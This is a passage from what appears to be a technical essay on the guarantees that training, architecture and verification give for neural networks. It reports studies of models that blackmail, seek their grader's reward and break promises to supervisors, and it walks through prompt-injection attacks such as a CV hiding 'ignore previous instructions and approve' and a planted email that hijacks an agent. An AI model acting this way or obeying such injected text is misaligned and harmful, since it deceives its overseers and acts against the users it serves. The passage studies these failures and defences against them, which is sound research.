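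The second row is the closest the study comes to a patch, and it had surprisingly little effect, even though every transcript showed the model declining a very similar temptation. Better answers lowered the test scores, but training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The advice data, in which the user has to make the decision rather than the model, produced the best overall audit result with a small fraction of the tokens.

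That is evidence against a pessimistic reading of the argument, that every repair fixes only its own case. In a further experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports even wider generalization. AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

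These results confirm that one round of retraining can remove many failures, but developers learn how far the improvement extends by testing the finished model. The loss did not show that 3 million tokens of advice would work as well as 85 million tokens of near copies of the test. When Claude did not rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, even though the scenarios were the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% on their tests, which a later Claude model achieved, does not guarantee safety in every situation.

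Some models may learn to do whatever their grader, the automated process that scores them, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what the developer wants. Both receive the same score, so ordinary training cannot easily distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tries to separate the two. The researchers took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that rewarded capability and included no safety training, then fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at any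 cost.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The early snapshot broke the promise in 40% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and in 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The late snapshot broke it in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively. The gap widened similarly in a test about falsifying reports.

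The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a tester who saw only that copy would conclude that the model usually keeps its word, when its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The evidence is limited, since the documents were artificial, the snapshots were not released products, and on some coding tasks the gap grew only slightly or not clearly at all. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right party. It failed mainly for the model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of four tasks.

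Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives a less hopeful summary than *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* came from searching through many datasets for those that generalised. Together they suggest that training can generalise widely but that it is hard to predict when it will, so the developer gets a better-behaved model without a guarantee about its behaviour on every input.

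### A training procedure that carries a proof

Training can nevertheless come with a guarantee when the property concerns the procedure itself. The best example is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the result. Let A be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible trained networks,

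Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that had a 1% chance without a given patient's record has at most a 2.7% chance with it.

Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, achieved this with two changes to gradient descent. At each step the computer draws a random batch, computes a separate gradient for each example, and clips it, which means scaling it down if it is longer than a fixed limit. In the one-weight network, the example with input 2 and target 6 has a starting gradient of −16. If the target were corrupted to 6,000, the gradient would be −23,992. With a limit of 1, both gradients become −1, so the corrupted example affects the step no more than the normal one. The computer then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and takes the step. A separate calculation tracks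 the total privacy lost over all the steps.

The privacy proof does not depend on what the network learned. Clipping limits the size of every gradient whatever the data and weights are, the noise hides a contribution of that size, and the privacy losses over successive steps add up in a known way. The guarantee also covers any later use of the trained network, so no prompt can get around it. It assumes that the code draws its batches and noise as the proof requires. There is no known operation like clipping that would limit deception at each step and still limit it when the steps are combined.

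Training with this guarantee also lowers accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with ε = 8, compared with about 98.3% without privacy. At that setting e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak. It also doesn't prevent a network from producing false statements, or from revealing a secret that appears in many training examples, because the factor grows to e^(kε) for a group of *k* examples. For the same reason, the definition limits how much an attacker can raise the chance of any particular bad outcome by planting one example in the training data, but it sets no useful limit when the attacker plants thousands.

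## What an architecture guarantees for every setting of the weights

Clipping limits each training example's influence whatever the network has learned, because fixed code does the clipping. Fixed code inside a network can likewise guarantee a property of the network's outputs. Someone who tampered with the weights could not break such a guarantee without also changing the code.

### Causal masking

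Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, which keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, scores how relevant every position is to the one being updated, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the vector. The second changes each vector without using any other position.

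A causal mask replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity before the softmax. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the scores for updating the second are 1, 2 and 3. Without the mask, the weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With the mask, they are 0.27, 0.73 and exactly 0, because the exponential of minus infinity is 0.

If the code applies the causal mask in every layer, the output at position *t* does not depend on later tokens, whatever the weights. Before the first layer, the vector at *t* depends only on token *t*. Each layer builds the new vector at *t* only from the vectors at positions up to *t*. If those vectors depend only on tokens up to *t*, so does the new one, and by induction this holds after every layer.

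The mask lets a network learn to predict every next token of a passage in one training run without access to the answers. It only stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so everything earlier in a text can affect everything later. A hostile sentence in a web page can therefore influence the whole answer that follows it. Giving instructions and data separate embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) does not change this, because attention still mixes the two.

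### Valid probabilities and symmetry

The softmax at the end of a language model makes its outputs a valid probability distribution, apart from rounding. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) lists it among several common components that enforce a constraint. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, keeps a number between 0 and 1, and a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output is never negative. These constraints don't make the values correct, since a model can give 99% probability to the wrong word and still output a valid distribution.

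Some architectures guarantee a symmetry. A network f is permutation-equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else:

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)) for every reordering π.

If attention uses no mask and no position information, reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, whatever the weights. This is because each output depends only on its own vector and a sum over all positions, which is the same in any order. For example, adding the average of a list to each entry turns (1, 2, 6) into (4, 5, 9), and (6, 1, 2) into (9, 4, 5). A chemist can use such a network on a molecule knowing that the numbering of the atoms does not affect the prediction. Language models add position information because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things.

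Convolution gives a similar guarantee for images. It applies the same small set of weights at every place, so shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. This guarantee can fail at the edges, where the weights extend past the image and the gap has to be filled. Wrapping the image around keeps the symmetry exact, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found that filling the gap with zeros worked better. They suspected that the zeros were revealing where the edge was. When they kept the wrap-around and supplied position information separately, the network did better still.

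### Monotonic and convex networks

A bank might want a credit model whose score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. A designer can guarantee this by making every weight between income and the score non-negative and using activations (the simple functions between layers) that never decrease as their input rises. When income rises, each layer's outputs, and therefore the score, rise or stay level. Training adjusts an unrestricted number *v* for each of these weights, and the network uses e^v, which is always positive, as the weight.

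An input-convex network guarantees that its output is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of its input. Each layer may use the original input with weights of any sign, but it must combine the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights and then apply a convex activation that never decreases, such as a ReLU. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and such an activation keeps it convex. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an engineer who uses the network to predict the cost of running a plant can reliably find the settings with the lowest predicted cost, though the prediction may be wrong.

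These restrictions also exclude functions that someone may want. A network with only non-negative weights and ReLUs is convex as well as monotonic, so it can't represent a score that rises and then levels off, however long it trains. Different activations remove that problem, but if a score should fall as an input rises, a monotonic network will get it wrong for every setting of the weights.

### What one forward pass can compute

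The work a transformer of fixed size does in one forward pass, a single run from input to output, grows roughly as n² for a text of *n* tokens, because attention compares every position with every other. Complexity theorists have proved that the time needed to decide who wins from a given chess position, with chess generalised to boards of any size, grows faster than any power of the board's size. So no setting of the weights can give the right answer for every board in one forward pass.

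The fixed number of layers gives a sharper limit. If a transformer's numbers have only about log *n* digits, where *n* is the input length, it can compute only what a threshold circuit can compute with a fixed number of layers of gates, each checking whether enough of its inputs are on. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that these circuits can't evaluate every logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not", because formulas can be nested more deeply while the number of layers stays the same.

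Both limits apply to a single pass, for inputs of unlimited length. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs the network once for each token, and each run can build on the last. The theorems don't show that a model would have to write out any elaborate deception where a monitor could read it, because they don't establish how many layers it takes to mislead a user. A short false answer may take very few.

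### Lipschitz bounds

The guarantees so far say little about how sensitive a network is to small changes, which attackers exploit when they add an invisible disturbance to a photograph. A function F has Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The bounds of successive layers multiply. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the bound is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The bound of a ReLU is 1.

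Take a network with two inputs and two layers. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 3 and 1 and applies a ReLU, and the second multiplies the results by 1 and 2:

F₁ = max(0, 3x₁)
F₂ = 2 · max(0, x₂)

The spectral norms are 3 and 2, so the network's bound is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, but the smallest valid bound is 3. The first layer stretches x₁ the most and the second stretches x₂ the most, while multiplying the norms treats both layers as if they stretched the same direction the most. This gap can grow with every layer.

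If F₁ and F₂ are scores for two classes, the bound yields a certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial, give the rule that the winning class stays the same for any change to the input no longer than

(highest score − second highest score) / (L · √2).

For the input (2, 1), the scores are 6 and 2, so the certified distance is 4/(6 × 1.41), or 0.47. The nearest input where the two classes tie is 1.11 away, so the certificate is correct but covers less than half of the true distance.

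To fix the bound for every setting of the weights, a designer can let training adjust a free matrix and have the network use that matrix divided by its spectral norm. Each layer, and therefore the network, then has a bound of 1 whatever training does. Some earlier methods added a penalty that pulled the matrices towards this condition, but Brau and colleagues point out that this leaves them only close to it. The certificate improves when training under the bound widens the gap between the scores. Division alone doesn't improve it, because in the example it divides both the scores and L by six, which leaves the distance at 0.47.

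Hu and colleagues scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion weights and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their largest model classified 57.0% of images correctly, and for 41.2% the answer was both correct and certified against any change of length up to 36/255. This length is small, equivalent to changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by about a tenth of one of its 255 steps. For a length of 1, a separately trained model classified 41.0% correctly, with 22.4% both correct and certified. Ordinary classifiers get more than 80% right, so the guarantee comes with a considerable loss of accuracy.

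A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong will stay wrong throughout the certified distance. The software that computes certificates can fail too. Brau and colleagues note that a common way to calculate the spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. They describe a demonstration in which a published certifier certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a distance where adversarial examples were common. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, gives a similar certificate for any classifier, but only with high probability.

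### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

Standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that covers all possible vectors. Its scores are products of two vectors that both come from the input, so they change faster the larger the input is. The softmax does not cause this, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that its outputs change at most half as much as the scores. A real language model has a finite number of possible inputs, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, so a finite bound does exist, though it may be too large to be useful.

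Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy a transformer loses when its Lipschitz bound is kept small. A transformer normally adds each layer's result to its input, which can double the bound at every layer, so they used a weighted average instead. They also scaled the attention scores down further than usual, removed the normalisation steps, and limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step. They trained transformers with 145 million weights on internet text and measured accuracy as the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

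| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training data and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound allows the output to change by 1 when the input changes by 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is smaller than any nonzero number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The network is almost certainly much less sensitive than this. Its largest internal value on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But a certificate has to use the proven bound, so the network's lower sensitivity in practice doesn't improve the certificate.

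Later work has not closed the gap. Hu and colleagues scaled to billions of weights by leaving out attention, and as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. An alternative form of attention compares vectors by distance instead of multiplying them. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this gives a bound that depends on the length of the text but not on the magnitude of the input values.

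Even a tight bound might not suit language. Brau and colleagues mention a method that measures the distance between texts in edits, so that a certificate covers every text within a few edits of the original. But adding "not" to a request is a single edit that should change a good model's answer, while a paraphrase of a harmful request may be fifty edits away and should get the same refusal.

### Output layers that enforce a limit

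A projection layer moves any forbidden output to a permitted one. Suppose a network sets the power of two heaters, in kilowatts, on a circuit that can supply 10. With the raw output f, the limit a·y ≤ b, a = (1, 1) and b = 10, the nearest permitted output is

y = f − a · max(0, a·f − b) / ‖a‖².

If the network's raw output is (8, 6), the total is 14, which is 4 too many. The squared length of *a* is 2, so the layer subtracts 4/2 = 2 from each number and outputs (6, 4). A raw output of (3, 5) is within the limit and passes through unchanged. The formula works for any raw output, so the limit holds for every setting of the weights. The limit can also change with the input, for example when other appliances are using the circuit.

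Enforcing several limits at once is harder. If the network proposes (12, −1), the formula gives (11.5, −1.5), which meets the total but makes the impossible negative power worse. Raising the second number to zero then breaks the total again. Min and Azizan's method enforces such limits together in one calculation, and here it gives (10, 0). It assumes that some permitted output exists and that the limits are independent of one another, so there can't be more limits than outputs, counting an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity as one. Forbidding negative power on the first heater as well would violate the independence assumption, because there would be three limits on two outputs.

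*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that HardNet can output a forbidden point when the limits are not independent. CAffNet's layer treats each possible combination of limits as exact equations. Among the solutions that satisfy all the limits, it outputs the one nearest to the raw output. For the raw output (12, −1) with all three heater limits, and leaving out a trainable adjustment, there are six combinations. Three of them give permitted points, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), and the layer outputs (10, 0). The number of combinations can reach 2^m − 1 for *m* limits, which is more than a million for 20 limits on 20 outputs.

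Enforcing curved limits usually takes a repeated calculation that gets closer to the answer with each round. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two simple sets whose overlap is the permitted region. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces a curved limit with a straight approximation, takes a step, and approximates again. Stopping early can leave an output slightly outside the permitted region. *SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for limits such as a cap on an engine's total thrust in any direction. Its layer solves at most one equation per limit, and even a rough solution gives a permitted output.

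| Layer | Limits it handles | What holds when the calculation stops | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet, by Min and Azizan | Linear, no more than the number of outputs | All limits | A permitted output exists, and the limits are independent |
| CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues | Linear, any number | All limits | A permitted output exists |
| SOC-Net, by Oh and colleagues | Caps on the length of a vector and similar "second-order cone" limits | All limits | Each limit can be met, and meeting one does not restrict the others |
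| Πnet, by Grontas and colleagues | Convex sets, meaning sets without dents or holes | Equations exactly, other limits approximately | Some output satisfies the limits with room to spare |
| HardNet++, by Goertzen and colleagues | Nonlinear equations and limits | All limits, to a chosen tolerance | The limits are smooth, and violations always leave a usable slope towards a solution |

Constraints with an "or", such as "pass the obstacle on the left or on the right", are not convex. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) handles rules that can be written as linear constraints with integer variables, and *ShardNet* (2026) trains controllers under non-convex constraints.

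Projection can make training harder. The proposals (8, 6) and (10, 8) both become (6, 4), so they have the same loss, and gradient descent gets no signal to move from one toward the other. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) uses a layer that sends every proposal to a different point strictly inside the permitted set. This keeps the gradients informative, but the outputs never reach the boundary. The restriction need not hurt accuracy. Min and Azizan prove that their networks can approximate any continuous function that respects the limits, and Zhao and colleagues report no violations and an average squared error 73% lower than that of a network trained with penalties.

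These layers enforce only the limit that someone wrote down. If the circuit in the example actually trips at 9 kilowatts, the layers will not keep the heaters from tripping it.

### Grammar-constrained decoding

Language models choose tokens rather than set numbers, so the corresponding technique restricts which tokens can come next. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted texts, such as all valid JSON. At each step, a program finds the tokens that could still lead to a complete permitted text, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Every step keeps the text completable, so any text the model finishes obeys the grammar. If the model reaches its length limit first, the text is left incomplete.

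This gives tokens a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot do, but only if they break the format. Suppose a form has a field "approved" that must be true or false, and the model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.60, "true" 0.10 and "false" 0.05. The program discards everything except the last two and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. The form is certain to be valid, but it will probably record an approval to which the model gave only a 10% chance. The constraint hides the model's uncertainty unless the developer also permits a value that expresses it, such as "unclear".

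A grammar can rule out kinds of actions as well as typing errors. If a grammar limits a model to database commands that read records, no prompt or setting of the weights can make the model write one that deletes them. The model can still write a command that reads the wrong customer's records, because that command has the same form as the correct one.

### Where the formulas run out

Every guarantee in this section has a formula that a computer can evaluate from inputs and outputs alone. Under causal masking, two texts that agree up to position *t* produce the same output at *t*. A projection layer's output *y* satisfies a·y ≤ b, and a grammar defines which strings are valid. "Harmful" and "honest" have no such formula today, and the two seem to differ in whether they could have one.

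An architecture that learns its facts from data cannot guarantee that they are true. Suppose a network must answer the question "Is the bridge open?" Both answers have to be possible, since the bridge opens and closes. If training can teach the network either answer to the same prompt, some setting of the weights gives the false one. A guarantee for every setting would need fixed code that looks up whether the bridge is open, and then the weights would not affect the answer.

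Harm raises a similar difficulty, because it often depends on things that the text doesn't contain. The same dosage instructions may help one patient and kill another, and the same chemistry answer may go to a student or a poisoner. No function of the prompt and the answer can separate such cases, so an exact definition is impossible, but this doesn't rule out a stricter substitute of the kind that worked for SQL injection. The strictest would be a network that always refuses, which is harmless but useless. Min and Azizan use a similar case, a network with a constant output, to show that a constraint can be easy to satisfy and useless. A less extreme substitute often exists for a model that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, but nobody has found one for a model that writes free text. A trained classifier could stand in for the missing formula, but its mistakes would then become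 part of the guarantee, as with the oracle of Nazeri and colleagues.

Honesty is different, because it relates what a network states to what it represents internally as true, and both depend on the weights. The argument about the bridge doesn't rule out a guarantee that they match. Fixed code can already provide one in narrow cases. For example, if a program looks up a bank balance and copies it into the sentence, the network can't misreport the figure. A general version would need the network to keep its beliefs in a known place and to have nowhere else to keep them. Nobody knows how to build a capable network like that, or has shown that it is impossible. The vagueness of "honest" need not rule out a guarantee, since "private" was also vague until differential privacy captured part of its meaning in a formula that designers could enforce.

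## SQL injection and prompt injection compared

SQL injection and prompt injection can both occur when a program joins a developer's instructions and untrusted text into a single string. Engineers can rule out SQL injection by building the query differently. Nobody has found an equivalent for prompt injection, so comparing the two is a good test of the argument.

### How a parameterised query works

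SQL is the language that programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by name, and its code builds the command by joining strings:

```java
String query = "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'";
```

If a customer types `tom`, the database returns Tom's balance. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit security foundation, gives `tom' or '1'='1` as an example of a hostile input. The database then receives this command:

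```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', every row matches, and the attacker gets every customer's balance.

One possible fix is to escape the input, which means altering characters such as quotation marks so that they lose their special function. OWASP strongly discourages this, because the details differ between databases and it cannot guarantee that escaping will stop every attack. It recommends a parameterised query, in which a question mark holds the place of the input:

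```java
PreparedStatement p = connection.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?");
p.setString(1, name);
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Overview* of how programs communicate with the database, the database first parses the query, then binds the input to the placeholder, and then executes the query. Parsing works out the query's structure, which here is to return a particular column from the rows where the name equals some value. That structure is settled before the input arrives, so the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

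Nothing the customer types can change the structure of the command. This guarantee is exact, but it assumes that the database's code is correct and that the software in between sends the input separately from the command. Placeholders also can't stand for table names, column names or the sort order, so OWASP advises choosing those from a fixed list. And an attacker who types another customer's name will still get that customer's balance unless other code checks who is asking.

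Developers also have to use the method. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, Sony Pictures and LinkedIn were among the organisations breached through SQL injection in the 2010s, years after the flaw became known. The type check on query text that Kern describes enforces the method's use across a whole code base.

### A CV that contains an instruction

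An assistant for recruiters might join strings in the same way:

```python
prompt = "Score whether this CV meets our requirements.\n" + cv_text
```

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 to warn security professionals that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. The post describes a hypothetical job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

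A developer can have a database parse a query before the input arrives, but a language model has no such step. It only computes probabilities for the next token, and nothing in that computation marks a sentence as a command or as data. SQL's grammar gives every quotation mark a definite function, whereas "approve this CV" could be an order, a quotation, or a line from the CV of someone who designs recruitment software. Causal masking doesn't stop the input from influencing the answer, because the model writes its answer after both the instructions and the input.

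David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

OpenAI took a similar view that month of the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads pages and clicks on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one example found by OpenAI's own automated attacker, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO.

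A language model only predicts the next token, so nothing in it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. It can still learn to treat a CV differently from a request, and developers have tried several ways to teach it to do so.

### Delimiters and trained priority

The simplest way is to mark the boundary with delimiters, such as XML tags or special tokens around the CV. An attacker may be able to forge them. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that these markers share a vocabulary with the rest of the text, so a forged one has exactly the same embedding as a real one. An application can prevent forgery by reserving certain tokens and never producing them from untrusted text.

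Even genuine markers may have little effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags, such as those for a user's message or a tool's output, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they put real users' messages inside tool tags, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, across four open models, so the way the text was written outweighed the tag. The classifier doesn't measure the model's behaviour, but in 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the attacks succeeded far more often when it gave the injected command a high probability of being a user's message.

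Developers also train models to give some instructions priority over others. For each request whose data contains an injected instruction, SecAlign rewards an answer that follows the user and penalises one that follows the injection. This training can have effects the developer did not intend. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave a SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B school mathematics problems, each preceded by one worked example. It got 2.0% right, compared with 93.7% for the original model, and often answered the example instead of the question. Without the example, the two models scored almost the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested the same two models as email assistants whose user had asked only for read-only work such as a summary. When an email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply,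 the SecAlign model replied 88% of the time and the original 54%.

Pant and colleagues try to prove that no training of this kind can suffice. They require a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, to depend on what a stranger's text means and not on how it is encoded. Training covers only finitely many of the practically unlimited ways to encode a meaning, so correct behaviour in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. That is right, though it applies to nearly everything a network learns. Their proof then concludes that the model must violate the requirement for some encoding, which doesn't follow, because a network can generalise correctly without a guarantee. The requirement is also too weak to stop prompt injection, because a model that obeyed the hidden sentence in the CV however the candidate encoded it would satisfy it.

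### ASIDE

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) moved the marker out of the text and into the network. The application labels each piece of the input as instruction or data, and fixed code rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The code replaces each consecutive pair of numbers (a, b) in the embedding with (−b, a), so (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The word "approve" enters the network as one vector in the recruiter's request and as another in the CV, and nothing the candidate writes can prevent that. The rotation adds no weights. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks, so that it could learn to use the two versions.

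To measure instruction-data separation, they used an existing set of 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text. They added an unrelated instruction, called a probe, once to the instruction and once to the text, and checked whether the model carried it out. The score is

separation = (probes executed as instructions but not as data) / (probes executed as instructions).

A model with a perfect boundary would score 100%. The researchers tested six models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and compared each with a version that used special tokens and a prompt to mark the data. Rotation raised the score of every model, with gains from 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 for Mistral 7B. The Mistral result needs some caution, because the share of probes that the model executed as instructions fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, so its score rests on fewer cases. Zverev and colleagues attribute this fall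 to a brittle measure, since Mistral did slightly better on another test of usefulness. With rotation, the other five models scored between 64.1% and 83.1%.

They also ran two standard sets of attacks, BIPIA and StruQ, and the table gives the average share that succeeded across the six models.

| Attack | Ordinary embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
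| BIPIA, instructions hidden in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

### Why the label does not enforce the behaviour

ASIDE guarantees, for every setting of the weights, that data tokens enter the network rotated. The weights determine what effect the rotation has, and under some settings it has none. Suppose the embeddings use only the first coordinate of each pair, so that a token has the embedding (3, 0), which the rotation turns into (0, 3). If every layer uses only the sum of the two coordinates, it gets 3 in both cases, and the network's output is the same with or without the rotation.

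Training did not produce such weights. Zverev and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the start of the network, and still very well in later layers. When they gave injected text the unrotated embeddings used for instructions, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the rotation does affect behaviour. But the model still obeyed some injected instructions whose embeddings correctly marked them as data.

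Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation that their theorem requires. This separation avoids their impossibility proof but does not provide a guarantee, and ASIDE has worked poorly beyond the single requests it was designed for. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the model largely lost the ability to use tools, completing 10% of the tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others.

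Shilov and colleagues put the label into attention instead. Each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) multiplies the weight it gives to untrusted tokens by a learned number between 0 and 1, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Their strongest trained attacker succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B in 10% of cases with these gates and 85% with SecAlign. Training still sets the gate values, so the method improves the model's learned behavior but does not establish an invariant.

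Fixing every such gate at exactly 0 would give an invariant. By the same induction as for causal masking, the answer could not depend on the CV's content, whatever the other weights were. But then the model could not score the CV. A database can ignore what a customer's name means because it only needs to compare the name with other names, whereas the recruiter's model has to use what the CV means. An invariant would have to let the CV affect the score as evidence but not as an instruction, and nobody has stated that condition exactly.

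Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that separating instructions from data is the right condition. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. That claim may be false, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not help. An invented degree on a CV poses the same problem. Some tasks also require a model to follow instructions in a document, such as a guide to installing software. They argue informally that any fixed rule strict enough to block every false claim will also block true ones. The argument holds as long as the agent can't check the claim, but a recruiter can phone the university to check a degree.

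### Whether a learned habit is enough

People also lack a parser that separates instructions from data. A recruiter who finds "approve this CV" in a CV will not obey it, and employers rely on this without proof. Similarly, OpenAI wants users to trust its agent as they would a security-aware colleague. It trains the agent against the attacks that its automated attacker finds, then searches for new ones. This resembles the yearly repairs to cross-site scripting filters, except that retraining can also remove failures that nobody has found. The result may well be good enough for some uses. If a hidden instruction in a CV works on a screening assistant, an unsuitable candidate gets an interview, and the interviewer will probably notice the mistake.

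Unlike human colleagues, copies of a model all have the same weights, so wording that deceives one copy may deceive the copies at every company that uses the model, and an attacker can try thousands of versions of a message before sending one.

Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist mostly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking where text came from. A model that learns to treat requests to upload files as suspect will do the same when they come from its own user, and it may still miss an unfamiliar attack. No finite evaluation can establish security, as Shilov and colleagues accept, because attackers can adapt once they have seen a defence.

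A habit is therefore a reasonable defence where failures do little harm and attackers get few attempts. Failures can do more harm when an agent can send money. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and that designers should otherwise restrict what the model can do after it has read a stranger's text.

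## Proving properties of a network after training

A habit learned in training comes without a guarantee, but the finished network is a fixed mathematical function, and engineers can sometimes prove things about it. They choose a set X of inputs and a condition on the output, and ask:

for every x in X, does f(x) meet the condition?

A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. It proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output breaks the condition), or runs out of time. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, such as every position of an aircraft within some range, so the verifier has to calculate with whole sets rather than individual inputs.

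### Carrying intervals through a network

Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

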